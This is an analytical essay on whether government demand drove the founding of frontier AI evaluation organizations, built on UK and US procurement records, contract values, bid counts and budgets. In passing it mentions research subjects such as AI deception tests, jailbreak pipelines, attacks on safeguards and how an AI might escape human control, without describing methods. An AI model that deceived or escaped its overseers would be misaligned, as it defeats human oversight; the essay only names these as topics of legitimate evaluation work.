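The objection is weaker for ARC Evals. In 2022 its team derived its questions from an account of how an AI system might escape human control, and it hoped to influence developers' commitments. The research may therefore have influenced the policy, rather than the other way around. On its hiring page, METR credits its own work for developers' 2023 promise to the White House to test whether models could copy themselves. METR was trying to impress applicants, but it had been running such tests for about a year when developers made that promise. Policy probably shaped what Apollo and others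 wrote in 2024 more than it shaped what ARC Evals set out to measure in 2022.

Another possible explanation is that some founders chose evaluation because they could begin at once, whether or not the problem was neglected or governments wanted the work. *Twitter thread on AI safety evals* raises the worry that evaluations are "an unusually easy type of research to get started" with. A few people with access to a public model can write a test in weeks. This explanation fits the simpler question sets better than the work of ARC Evals, which needed many hours of skilled labour for each model.

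ARC Evals and Apollo are also a narrow basis for a general claim, because both came out of the same community of alignment researchers and relied on the same kind of donor. Barnes said in her talk that her team didn't have the capacity to study models that might help someone build a biological weapon, and that she wanted more people to work on it. Her remarks show that an alignment researcher saw a gap in biosecurity, but not that biosecurity specialists entered the field for the same reason. Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity company, doesn't test the view either, because it already existed.

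### Dates, income and bids

If founders came for the research problem, some organizations should have started before there was any sign of government customers, and the founding dates of the rest should follow advances in the models at least as closely as they follow ministers' announcements. The effects of the advances and the announcements are hard to separate, because better models also caused the announcements. Barnes remarked in early 2023 that people had become much less inclined to dismiss her worries as science fiction, a change that would have affected founders, donors and ministers at about the same time. The most useful cases are therefore organizations that started before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

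If founders came for the research problem, their early income should come from donors who care about it, with government contracts arriving only after an organization has results to show. Organizations that fail to win contracts should shrink or look for more donations, but keep working on the same subject. They should also be slow to change subject when a government changes its priorities. An evaluator founded to study deception that moved to chemical weapons as soon as a tender appeared would be evidence against this view.

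Founders who came for the research problem would be expected to bid selectively, competing for tenders that pay for research they already want to do and ignoring larger ones that do not, even when they are qualified. The shortage of AI safety organizations applying for European money, which SamuelK complained about in 2025, is consistent with this, though an organization put off by the paperwork would have behaved the same way. Tenders that closely matched an evaluator's existing research and were simple enough for a small team to enter would be the most informative cases. If evaluators ignored those too, they either had enough money from elsewhere or did not want a government as a client.

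## What the UK government bought, and from whom

The UK taskforce began buying evaluations before it announced any partners. In July 2023 DSIT hired Trail of Bits, an American cybersecurity company, for £164,700 to spend four weeks developing tests of models' cyber capabilities (DSIT, 2023). That September the taskforce named its first partners, including Trail of Bits and three non-profits: ARC Evals, the Center for AI Safety and the Collective Intelligence Project. Only Trail of Bits also appears as a supplier in the government's public award notices, which record who won a contract and for how much. The non-profits may have received sums too small to need a notice, or no money at all.

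Two larger contracts followed that month. Faculty, a London AI company founded in 2014, won one worth £487,325 (DSIT, *AI Safety Research Services*, 2023). Trail of Bits won the other, worth £406,100, for more cyber tests. This second contract with the company ended on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, which suggests that the taskforce wanted results to show there.

### Direct awards and competitions

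Both September contracts were direct awards, meaning DSIT chose a supplier without inviting others to bid. British procurement rules allowed this when competition was "absent for technical reasons". DSIT relied on that exemption in its *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023), stating that only Trail of Bits could supply the services. It recorded one bid for each contract, but because it did not ask any other firms, that number doesn't indicate how many could have done the work.

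In an open procedure any supplier can bid, while in a restricted procedure only suppliers selected by the ministry are invited to bid. For most of its larger contracts, the institute instead used a list of suppliers that the government had already approved. Some lists, called frameworks, usually stay closed to new suppliers until they expire. Others, called dynamic purchasing systems, accept new suppliers at any time.

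A ministry that uses such a list does not have to advertise the contract publicly, so a new evaluator that had not joined the list might never hear about it. The ministry can also sometimes buy directly from one supplier on the list, so a contract awarded this way does not prove that anyone competed for it unless the ministry also published the number of bids.

Official records sometimes conflict on how a contract was awarded. On Contracts Finder, one of the government's two procurement websites, DSIT (2023) described Trail of Bits' September contract as a purchase from a framework. On the other website, Find a Tender, it described the same contract as a direct award.

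### The contracts

The table lists 29 contracts the government awarded for the taskforce and the institute between July 2023 and December 2025. The values include later increases and are rounded to the nearest thousand pounds. "List" means a framework or dynamic purchasing system, and a dash means the notice gives no number of bids.

| Date | Supplier | Work | Value | Procedure | Bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
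| Jul 2023 | Trail of Bits | Cyber evaluations | £165,000 | List | – |
| Sep 2023 | Faculty | AI safety research | £487,000 | Direct award | 1 |
| Sep 2023 | Trail of Bits | Cyber evaluations | £406,000 | Direct award | 1 |
| Jan 2024 | Trail of Bits | Evaluation of safeguards | £256,000 | Direct award | 1 |
| Jan 2024 | Signature Science | Benchmarks | £149,000 | Direct award | – |
| Jan 2024 | Pattern Labs | Cyber evaluation, safeguards analysis | £293,000 | Direct award | – |
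| Jan 2024 | Faculty | Research on jailbreaks and misuse | £1,054,000 | Direct award | 1 |
| Jan 2024 | FutureHouse | Biology tests for models with tools | £235,000 | Direct award | 1 |
| Jan 2024 | Gryphon Scientific | Analysis and research | £392,000 | Direct award | 1 |
| Jan 2024 | Ginkgo Bioworks | Biology benchmarks | £290,000 | Direct award | 1 |
| Jan 2024 | Prolific | Participants for an uplift study | £220,000 | Direct award | 1 |
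| Feb 2024 | Rethink Priorities | Suites of evaluation tasks | £155,000 | Direct award | 1 |
| Mar 2024 | Turing Innovations | Red teaming with human experts | £161,000 | Direct award | 1 |
| Apr 2024 | Capgemini | Access to AI specialists | £4,500,000 | List | – |
| Jul 2024 | Deloitte | Chemistry and biology benchmarks | £400,000 | List | 4 |
| Aug 2024 | Imperial College Projects | Uplift trial in a laboratory | £210,000 | List | 2 |
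| Oct 2024 | Faculty | Mapping attacks on safeguards | £299,000 | List | – |
| Oct 2024 | Smarter Society | Running a fund for evaluations | £2,300,000 | List | – |
| Dec 2024 | Capgemini | Partner for developing evaluations | £1,875,000 | List | – |
| Dec 2024 | Frontier Economics | Research and analysis | £3,000,000 | Restricted | – |
| Jan 2025 | Prolific | Study participants | £1,400,000 | Restricted | – |
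| Jan 2025 | RAND Europe | Cyber uplift studies | £693,000 | List | – |
| Feb 2025 | Amber Labs | Strategy services | £4,900,000 | List | 4 |
| Feb 2025 | Deloitte | Chemistry and biology evaluations | £950,000 | Open | 3 |
| Apr 2025 | Capgemini | Business change services | £4,083,000 | List | – |
| Jul 2025 | Rethink Priorities UK | Research and evaluations on cyber and autonomy | £5,000,000 | List | 18 |
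| Aug 2025 | Prolific | Study participants | £5,000,000 | List | 2 |
| Oct 2025 | SaferAI | Review of the institute's risk assessment methods | £64,000 | Direct award | 1 |
| Dec 2025 | RAND Europe | Monitoring AI risks to infrastructure | £349,000 | List | – |

The contracts in the table add up to £39.3 million. The true total is probably somewhat higher, because the table omits the taskforce's October 2023 contracts with Advai and Gryphon Scientific, whose values are unknown. It also omits a £326,000 advisory contract with the consultancy Capgemini, which DSIT (2024) did not connect to the institute. Research grants and the National Physical Laboratory's 2026 contract for the Centre for AI Measurement are not included either.

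### The direct awards of early 2024

Between 1 January and 12 March 2024, the institute made ten direct awards worth £3.2 million. Two of them, together about a sixth of the money, went to organizations founded in 2023. Pattern Labs, a security company since renamed Irregular, received £293,151 for cyber evaluation and an analysis of safeguards (DSIT, 2024). FutureHouse, a San Francisco non-profit that builds AI tools for biologists, received £235,084 to test what models can do in biology when they have software tools (DSIT, 2024).

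Most of the rest went to established specialists. Trail of Bits tested safeguards under DSIT's *AI Safety Guardrails Evaluation* (2024). Turing Innovations, the commercial arm of Britain's national institute for data science and AI, supplied human experts to attack models under DSIT's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* (2024). Faculty had the largest contract, at £1.05 million. Its subjects included a "jailbreaking pipeline" and spear phishing (sending deceptive messages tailored to one victim) (BEIS, 2024). BEIS was a predecessor of DSIT, and its name still appeared on some notices.

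In eight of the ten cases, the government stated that only the chosen supplier could do the work. This is doubtful. BEIS's *Automated Benchmarking and Red Line Knowledge Identification (Bio)* (2024) named Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston biotechnology company, as the only possible supplier. Yet earlier that month DSIT (2024) had given Signature Science, a company in Texas, a contract with almost the same description. Signature may have covered chemistry while Ginkgo covered biology. But a few months later, four suppliers competed for DSIT's *LLM Bio Benchmarking* (2024), a contract for chemistry and biology benchmarks, and Deloitte won.

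It seems more likely that some suppliers could already have done Ginkgo's work in January than that several acquired the necessary skills in under six months. The institute was in a hurry, and a direct award is much faster than a competition. Ginkgo's contract lasted two months (Contracts Finder, 2024), and FutureHouse's lasted eight weeks.

The institute also extended several contracts instead of looking for other suppliers. It raised Pattern Labs' fee by half, from £195,434. DSIT's *Variation to "Analysis and Research"* (2024) records a similar increase, to £392,487, and four more weeks of work for Gryphon Scientific, an American biosecurity consultancy.

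These awards show strong demand for people who could start at once. A new evaluator with the right skills had a good chance of a first contract if the institute already knew about it. The awards offered much less to someone still considering starting an evaluation organization, because there was nothing to bid for and the work would be over within weeks.

### Who received the money

The split by type of supplier depends on how Rethink Priorities is classified. It is a research non-profit founded in 2018, but it was also Apollo Research's fiscal sponsor, so it could sign contracts for work that Apollo would do. The table below therefore counts it separately.

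| Type of supplier | Value | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations founded since 2022: Pattern Labs, FutureHouse, SaferAI | £0.59m | 1.5% |
| Rethink Priorities, possibly on behalf of newer projects | £5.16m | 13.1% |
| Older specialists: Trail of Bits, Faculty, Gryphon Scientific, Ginkgo Bioworks, Signature Science, Turing Innovations, Imperial College Projects, RAND Europe | £4.91m | 12.5% |
| Consultancies and service firms: Capgemini, Prolific, Amber Labs, Frontier Economics, Smarter Society, Deloitte | £28.63m | 72.9% |

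Some of these labels are debatable. Faculty does a good deal of consultancy, and classing it as a consultancy would remove £1.84 million from the older specialists' total. Deloitte bought Gryphon Scientific's business in April 2024, so it may have used the same biosecurity experts that the institute had hired directly a few months earlier. Reclassifying either company would not affect the newer organizations' share.

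Up to March 2024, about 95% of the money went to specialists, newer organizations and Rethink Priorities. Over the next 21 months, 81% went to consultancies and service firms, and the only direct contract with a supplier known to be new was worth £63,543. It went to SaferAI, a French non-profit that assesses how AI developers manage risk. DSIT hired it to review the institute's own methods (DSIT, 2025).

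A contract's value is often a ceiling rather than the amount the government eventually paid. For example, DSIT (2025) agreed a two-year, £3 million contract with the consultancy Frontier Economics but planned to order each project separately as needs arose, so the institute could have ordered less than the full amount. Large round sums, such as the £5 million contracts of 2025, may also be ceilings.

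Some of the money paid for services the institute needed for its own evaluations, not for evaluation by another organization. Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research, received contracts worth £6.62 million to find participants and provide a platform for reaching them. For the largest contract, DSIT (2025) expected about 20 uplift studies with an average of 200 participants, each lasting about four hours. That comes to roughly 16,000 hours of participants' time. It also planned 20 to 40 studies of how AI affects people, most with about 1,000 participants.

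Other contracts paid for running the institute. Amber Labs, a consultancy, won a £4.9 million contract that DSIT's *AISI RU Strategy Services* (2025) describes only as strategy services for the research unit. In April 2025 Capgemini won a £4.08 million contract for "business change services", which Contracts Finder (2025) links to a plan to turn the institute into an arm's-length body, a public organization with some independence from ministers.

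Another £8.68 million went to Capgemini and Smarter Society under contracts that may have passed money on to evaluators. Excluding those contracts and the spending on participants and administration, about £15.0 million was clearly spent on research or evaluation. The three organizations known to be new received 4% of that. If newer projects also did all of Rethink Priorities' work, the share would be 38%. A single contract accounts for nearly all of the difference.

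### Who did Rethink Priorities' work

Rethink Priorities received its first contract, for £155,012, in February 2024. DSIT's *Creating suites of tasks (‘evals’)* (2024) does not name a project or describe the tasks. Apollo probably did the work, but this is unconfirmed. Apollo's first-year review mentions a contract with the UK institute for tests of deception, which Rethink Priorities, as Apollo's sponsor, would have had to sign. DSIT also said that only Rethink Priorities could supply the tasks, which makes more sense if it was referring to Apollo's research, since few other groups specialized in deception.

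The second contract is much larger, but it is harder to attribute because DSIT did not name a project or any subcontractors. In July 2025 DSIT awarded Rethink Priorities UK up to £5 million, twice the initial estimate (*AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, 2025). The institute wanted research and evaluations to help officials understand security risks from AI and how to reduce them.

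Apollo was still under a fiscal sponsor in July 2025, and its research on deception is relevant to whether an autonomous model would escape control. But it did not specialize in cyber capabilities. It also did not mention governments as customers when it announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a company, which would be strange if it had just won a £5 million government contract. Who did the work is unconfirmed. It could also have been Rethink Priorities' own researchers, another project it sponsored, or several groups together.

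If only the first contract was Apollo's, the share of the £39.3 million that went to new evaluators rises from 1.5% to 1.9%.

### Whether 18 bids show a growing supply

The July 2025 contract drew 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized firms. In February 2024, DSIT had recorded a single bid for Rethink Priorities' earlier contract to build evaluation tasks. From these bid counts alone, the number of organizations able to do such work appears to have grown greatly in 17 months.

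Most of that increase could reflect the change of procedure, because a direct award produces one bid however many capable suppliers there are. Measuring growth would require two competitions for similar work, held some time apart. The contracts for chemistry and biology evaluations come closest, and bids for those fell from four in July 2024 to three in February 2025. The later contract was worth more than twice as much, and DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025) records an open procedure, so it should have attracted bidders more easily. Two competitions are too few to show that supply was shrinking, but they do not suggest that it was growing.

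The other published counts are also low. DSIT's *Human Uplift Studies* (2024) reports two bids for a laboratory trial in which people with varying knowledge of biology would attempt a task with help from internet search, a language model or a human expert. Amber Labs competed against three other bidders. Prolific competed against one for its £5 million contract, seven weeks after the contract that drew 18 bids. The size of the contracts therefore does not explain the difference in the number of bids.

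The subject of each contract may have affected who could bid. Recruiting thousands of participants requires a large existing pool of people, and a laboratory trial requires a laboratory, but many firms in the large cybersecurity industry could plausibly offer to test a model's hacking skills. DSIT's scoring of the bids may also have helped small firms with unusual expertise compete against cheaper consultancies, since it gave quality a weight of 70%, price 20% and social benefits 10%.

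The 13 small firms are the best evidence in the British contracts that demand had attracted evaluators, because they were willing to work on frontier models and prepared bids to do so. But they were not necessarily new firms. Some may have been ten-year-old cybersecurity consultancies expanding into a new line of business. DSIT did not name the losing bidders, so there is no way to count how many of them were founded in 2022 or later.

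Even the number 13 is somewhat uncertain, because the government labelled firms by size carelessly. It marked Faculty as small or medium-sized in January 2024 but not in 2023 or later in 2024. It listed Pattern Labs, then about a year old, as a larger firm. For Prolific's January 2024 contract, BEIS's *Human Uplift Study* (2024) marks the company as small or medium-sized, while DSIT (2024) marks it as neither.

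By mid-2025, many suppliers were interested in at least one kind of frontier evaluation. This supports the modest claim that a large contract leads existing firms to offer a new service. We would need to know who the 17 losing bidders were to tell whether the contract also led anyone to start an organization.

### Buying through intermediaries

In December 2024 DSIT hired Capgemini, a large consultancy, for £1.88 million (DSIT, 2025). The contract contains the clearest statement that the institute wanted to create a market, describing it as "seeking to stimulate the wider safety research marketplace". Part of the plan was to hire "a series of partners" to help develop evaluations for frontier models, and Capgemini was to support this work.

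This is close to what supporters of the demand view would want a government to do. But the contract lasted just over three months, and DSIT marked it as unsuitable for voluntary organizations and social enterprises, which would include many non-profit evaluators. Those evaluators could still have worked under Capgemini, but the notice does not name any that did or state how much of the money was for them.

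Capgemini already had a similar role. In April 2024 DSIT had given it a contract worth up to £4.5 million to help the institute find specialists inside and outside the company (DSIT, 2024). An intermediary like this can help a small evaluator get paid without having to qualify as a government supplier. But the intermediary also takes a share of the budget and makes it harder for others to see that the evaluator has won government work.

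The evaluation fund worked in a similar way. In October 2024 the AI Safety Institute gave Smarter Society, a small London firm, £2.3 million to administer the fund, which was to pay for outside evaluations and for research on jailbreaks. The institute had allowed for up to £5.3 million. It is unclear whether the £2.3 million included payments to evaluators or only the cost of administration, although it would be a lot for five months of administration alone. The institute did not publish the award until October 2025, so the notice cannot have encouraged anyone to enter the field before then.

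Two weeks after the Smarter Society contract began, the institute announced a bounty for new evaluations. It invited outsiders to propose and build either tests of dangerous capabilities, especially autonomous action, or better software for running models as agents. Given the timing, the fund may have paid for the bounty, but this too is unconfirmed.

A bounty is open to people who could never win a normal contract, such as students or researchers working at weekends. It could have helped someone discover a talent for evaluation and build a record of finished work. But a payment for one test is unlikely to support an organization, and a person can collect it without founding one.

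Subcontracting can also send money to firms not named in award notices. Faculty's October 2024 contract was to map how attackers might get past the safeguards of leading models. Its order form, DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024), lists two subcontractors, Blacksmiths Group and Tulpa. Deloitte expected to subcontract laboratory studies making up 9% of its larger contract.

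Under these arrangements, new evaluators could have received at most about £14.4 million, or 37% of the total, not counting other subcontracts. This assumes that Capgemini and Smarter Society passed on all of the £8.68 million to new evaluators, and that newer projects did all the work for Rethink Priorities. The real share is between 1.5% and 37%, and probably much closer to 1.5%, because intermediaries keep a fee and also hire older firms.

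DSIT recognized that small specialists had trouble winning its contracts. In February 2026 it hired Capgemini again, for £4.5 million, to manage work for the institute and other AI teams. DSIT's *AI Services Delivery Partner* (2026) explains that some suppliers were "niche or emergent" and lacked the capacity to apply to join the government's lists. If this was still true about two and a half years after the taskforce began buying evaluations, the usual process for awarding contracts had been a poor way to reach new organizations.

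The institute had considered a more direct approach. In January 2025 DSIT's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025) invited suppliers to discuss a new framework for frontier AI research, worth an estimated £19.5 million over three years. The framework would have covered subjects from chemistry and cyber misuse to deception and autonomous systems. Suppliers would have needed a basic cybersecurity certificate and the ability to handle sensitive government information.

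For a founder, £6.5 million a year of specialized work was more promising than a string of eight-week contracts. But DSIT warned that it was not obliged to go ahead with the framework. It expected to open the competition in May 2025, yet in July and August it used an existing list of AI suppliers to award £10 million of work on subjects the framework would have covered. The framework may have been late, or DSIT may have dropped it. Anyone who started an evaluator because of the January announcement would have had to compete for that work through the existing list.

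### The institute as an employer

The institute spent much more on its own work than on these contracts, which together average just under £16 million a year. Its budget is roughly £60 million a year, about eight times that of its American counterpart. Even if it had paid every contract in full, about three-quarters of that budget would have been left for its own staff, computing and research grants.

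This made the institute a rival to outside evaluators as well as a customer. In May 2024 it had about twice as many technical researchers as Apollo had staff. Many of the people it hired would have been natural recruits for an outside evaluator, and some might have founded one. A government job offered work on unreleased models without constant fundraising. Some people may later leave the institute to start evaluators, with contacts and experience they could not have acquired elsewhere, but during 2023–2025 the institute was hiring from a very small pool of people.

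Hiring also changed what the institute needed to buy. In 2023 it had few evaluators, so it paid Trail of Bits to develop cyber tests from scratch. By February 2025 it could design evaluations itself. It asked Deloitte to write questions and grading rubrics, provide expert answers for comparison, and grade the models' answers. It promised "detailed guidance" for each task. A consultancy can do this work without its own ideas about how to evaluate a model if it can find enough chemists and biologists.

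Under its contracts with Prolific, the institute likewise designs the study and pays the company to find participants. DSIT added £400,000 to a £1 million contract with Prolific because it could not move studies to another supplier halfway through (*Platform and Recruitment Support*, 2025).

The institute's growing skill therefore helps explain why so much of the money went to consultancies and service firms after March 2024. An official body that knows little about evaluation has to buy expertise, which favours specialists, including new ones. Pattern Labs and FutureHouse won their contracts in the brief period when the institute had money but not yet enough staff. Once such a body has its own experts, it can buy labour and participants on a large scale. The institute still paid for outside expertise in some areas. For example, DSIT hired RAND Europe, a policy research institute, to design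 and run uplift studies on cyberattacks (DSIT, 2025).

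## Whether the US government paid outside evaluators

The US institute worked with many more outside organizations than the UK institute did, but it paid few of them. Most had agreements to cooperate, under which each side covered its own costs. The earliest clear case of the institute buying evaluations dates from August 2025, 21 months after the White House announced the institute and more than two years after the UK taskforce hired Trail of Bits.

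### A consortium of unpaid members

In November 2023 NIST invited organizations to join a consortium that would support the new institute, and gave them 75 days to apply. More than 600 applied, and over 200 had joined by 8 February 2024, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*. Membership later passed 280. The consortium was to develop guidelines and tools in nine areas, including benchmarks for potentially harmful capabilities and methods for red teaming.

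The first members included Anthropic, Apple, Bank of America and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest US trade union federation (NIST, 2024). Apollo Research, which had launched less than nine months earlier, was also a member. A new evaluator could therefore start working with the US government quickly, but the work was unpaid.

The 600 applications are poor evidence that government demand attracted evaluators. Applying took little effort, and many applicants probably wanted a say in standards that might later apply to their own products.

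Membership also has limited value as advertising, at least under the terms NIST introduced in 2026. Members may describe their role only in a fixed statement, which includes the disclaimer that NIST "does not endorse any product or service used". They must also submit any opinion article about the consortium to NIST for clearance before publication, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*.

### Why the partners received no money

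Each member of the consortium signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a standard contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 3710a*, the government may contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, "but not funds to non-Federal parties". The partner may contribute money as well as these resources, but the government cannot pay an evaluator through a CRADA.

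The same law requires laboratories to give small firms special consideration when they choose partners. A partner can keep the rights to inventions that its own employees make. It also gets first refusal on a licence for inventions by NIST's researchers, according to NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA)* (2009). These terms are more useful to a company with a product to improve than to a non-profit that urgently needs money for salaries.

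The law excludes ordinary purchases from its definition of a CRADA. To pay a partner, the institute would need a separate contract.

The testing agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024 were memoranda of understanding. NIST announced that, in return for access to the companies' models, the US AI Safety Institute planned to work with the UK AI Safety Institute to suggest safety improvements. That November, the two institutes published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Developers got free testing from a government body with access to security experts, which may have slightly reduced their need to pay someone else for it.

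### Scale AI and 20 months of work on DualChem

In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute made Scale AI the first outside evaluator authorized to assess models on its behalf. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reported that the two would develop the test criteria together and that Scale's research laboratory would lead the company's side of the work. The tests were to cover subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and coding. Until then the institute had tested only large developers' models, and Scale's involvement was supposed to open voluntary testing to smaller developers.

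The agreement was a CRADA, so Scale received no federal money under it. Scale could afford this because it already had a business supplying training data to AI developers. Scale had also approached the government on its own initiative. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, told FedScoop that the idea came from Scale's conversations with the institute soon after the institute was set up.

The first benchmark, DualChem, appeared on 28 October 2026, 20 months after the agreement. It covered chemistry, which was not among the subjects Scale had named at the start. Chemists wrote its 600 questions, and the institute and other government experts helped decide its scope and how to classify the questions. Unlike DualChem, earlier safety tests mostly used openly harmful requests, which a model can refuse without turning away honest researchers.

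Scale scored about 30 models, which averaged roughly 50%, and also measured how much a model helped people. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that participants with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on dual-use tasks without a model and 48% with one. This is a large improvement, but the participants already had some training, so the study does not show how much a model would help someone with none. A better score also does not prove that someone could carry out the procedure in a laboratory.

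Scale also compared how models and experts rated the severity of the risk in a question, and found that their ratings matched only weakly. Sehwag, who led the research, had expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but found no such pattern. The finding is useful to a government because it suggests that training a model to notice danger would not be enough to make it refuse.

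Sehwag does not explain why the work took 20 months. The Commerce Department changed the institute's name and priorities four months after the agreement, which may have delayed it, and neither side had a paying customer waiting. The UK institute's early contracts for tests of biological knowledge lasted about two months, but they may have produced something much smaller.

Fenkell said Scale "could easily go build this over and over again" in other fields. Scale might do so, but a new evaluator would have needed another source of income to follow its example. The institute has signed at least one other CRADA, with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for sharing sensitive data securely. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* describes joint research, and the same ban on funding applies to that work.

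### The contracts for chemical and biological tests

The institute did buy some evaluations. On 14 August 2025 NIST signed agreements with five suppliers to develop tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology. NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) names them as:

- Battelle Memorial Institute, a large research contractor in Ohio
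- Deloitte Consulting
- Frontier Design Group, in Virginia
- SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in Massachusetts
- Signature Science, a scientific consultancy in Texas.

Deloitte and Signature Science had already sold similar work to the UK institute.

These were basic ordering agreements, which set the terms for future purchases but do not oblige the government to buy anything. They run for a year from 18 August 2025, and NIST can extend them by a year up to four times. The ceiling is $3 million, but it is unclear whether the five suppliers share it or have $3 million each. Over the full five years, each supplier would receive an average of at most $120,000 a year if they share the ceiling, or $600,000 if they do not.

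SecureBio received its first order, for $331,800, on 17 October 2025. It is the only order listed on *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*, a page from Federal Compass, a company that tracks federal contracts. The order is worth less than the full cost of employing one technical specialist in government for a year, which the think tank IFP estimates at about $350,000.

The contract was still important for SecureBio, because the US institute seems to have been its first large government customer for biological evaluations. When SecureBio later won work from the European Commission, it called this its second major government contract for such evaluations, after the American one (SecureBio, 2026). SecureBio must already have had expertise to offer, however, because NIST gave bidders only 17 days, from 22 April to 9 May 2025. NIST also warned them that it might cancel the purchase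 if it could not get the necessary approvals, and that it would not refund bidding costs.

Signature Science gives a clearer example of demand changing what an organization does. The company launched its AI safety service in 2023, and writes that worries about misuse had prompted AI developers and agencies such as NIST to seek help from scientists (Signature Science, 2025). Its staff attack models to see whether they reveal dangerous information, and run uplift studies in laboratories. This fits a modest version of the demand view, in which an existing consultancy, owned by a larger research institute, expected customers and added a service about two years before the US institute selected it. But the company mentions developers alongside agencies, and its first known government customer for this work was British.

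The institute spent at least $331,800 on outside evaluators and may have spent more through other orders or contracts.

The Defense Department also hired an outside company, Scale, on a one-year contract in 2024 to work out how to test and evaluate the department's own large language models, according to FedScoop's report on the 2025 agreement. An armed force mainly needs to know whether a model is reliable enough for its purposes, rather than whether the model could help someone make a weapon. The contract shows that the federal government would pay for testing when it planned to use the results itself. Like most of the British money, this funding went to an established company.

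### How much the institute could have spent

The institute received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, which begin in October of the previous calendar year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In July 2024 it also received $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects in federal agencies. The head of NIST said the money would speed up "the development of AI testing capabilities", according to GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). IFP treats the award as a loan spread over two years.

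IFP has also estimated what it would cost the institute to do everything the Trump administration has asked of it. In that estimate, contracts and grants come to 10% of the cost of staff and overheads, and computing comes to 8%. The last column of the table applies the same proportions to the institute's actual budgets to give a rough idea of what it could have spent on outsiders.

| Fiscal year | Regular budget | Share of loan | Total | Possible contracts and grants |
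|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10m | – | $10m | $0.8m |
| 2025 | $10m | about $5m | about $15m | $1.3m |
| 2026 | $10m | about $5m | about $15m | $1.3m |
| 2027 (requested) | $27m | – | $27m | $2.3m |

On these assumptions, the institute could have spent about $3.4 million outside government in its first three fiscal years. It could have spent a larger share only by hiring fewer people. The UK institute's contracts averaged just under £16 million a year, more than the American institute's entire budget.

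Given the amounts in the table, the $3 million ceiling seems more likely to be shared than separate. A shared ceiling would allow $0.6 million a year over five years, which fits within those amounts. Five separate ceilings would allow $3 million a year, more than twice what the institute could probably afford in 2026. Separate ceilings are still possible, because agencies often set ceilings they do not expect to reach.

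NIST planned larger investments in other subjects. It announced plans to invest up to $70 million over five years in a single institute for AI in manufacturing. That is up to $14 million a year, about as much as the whole budget of the institute that tests frontier models.

### Rules for agencies that buy AI

The federal government could also have created demand by asking its AI suppliers for test results from an outside evaluator, but the main government-wide rules of 2024 and 2025 did not do this. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for federal agencies, told them to test AI systems that could affect people's rights or safety before using them. Someone who had not helped develop the system had to review it, but that person could work in another office of the same agency.

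The Trump administration replaced these rules in April 2025. The new rules still required agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, and still allowed them to do the review in-house. An agency could hire an outside evaluator, but it would usually want to know whether a system made fair and accurate decisions about, for example, benefit claims. Evaluators of deception or biological risks would have gained little work.

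### New agreements and a classified test

In May 2026 the institute signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and confirmed that it had renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Together, these gave it access to models from most of the leading American developers. Axios called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was reportedly pushed out as the institute's director after four days, and Chris Fall took over.

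On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that told a small group of national security officials to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. Participation is voluntary, and developers whose models pass a certain threshold are asked to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to selected partners. The White House had finished the framework for these tests by early August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

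This arrangement has no formal role for outside evaluators. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, as Mingyan Liu points out in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Liu argues that nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch the agency's mistakes. The NSA could hire contractors without announcing it, so some evaluators may be paid for this work, but they would need security clearances and secure premises, which few new organizations have.

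According to NIST, the institute itself remained responsible for leading unclassified evaluations. NIST also revived the consortium, which it had renamed and opened to new members in May. It expected activity to "resume in earnest" in August, including work by a group on chemical and biological security that it was restarting. Members still sign CRADAs, so they cannot be paid for taking part.

### Whether a founder could have planned around this buyer

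A founder deciding in 2023 or 2024 whether to start an evaluator could see that the US government was interested in outside testing, but had no clear sign that it would pay evaluators. The executive order had created an institute, hundreds of organizations had joined its consortium, and leading developers had agreed to share their models. Yet the institute had a budget of $10 million and no published plan to buy tests regularly. When it did ask for bids, in April 2025, the request covered only chemistry and biology, and a founder who started work that day would have been too late to compete.

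Political change added to bidders' risk. The institute asked for bids in April, and by the time it chose its suppliers in August it had a new name and new priorities. The purchase went ahead, which suggests that chemical and biological risks were a politically safer subject than most, but bidders could not have known it would. Axios reported that people had expected the institute to turn from safety to speeding up AI when Trump's term began.

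Supporters of the demand view could answer that founders were betting the government would become a larger buyer. That bet looked better by 2026, but because of events that someone deciding in 2023 could not have known about. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would give the institute $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought the right figure was closer to $100 million. Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote the same month that the ability of both government and private industry to evaluate frontier AI would become more critical.

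Even a much larger institute might spend little on outside evaluators. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House committee that the institute needed money to recruit talented people for "tours of duty" in government. Under IFP's own assumptions, its full budget of $84 million would leave about $7 million a year for contracts and grants. That could support several small evaluators, but much of it would probably go to contractors such as Battelle and Deloitte.

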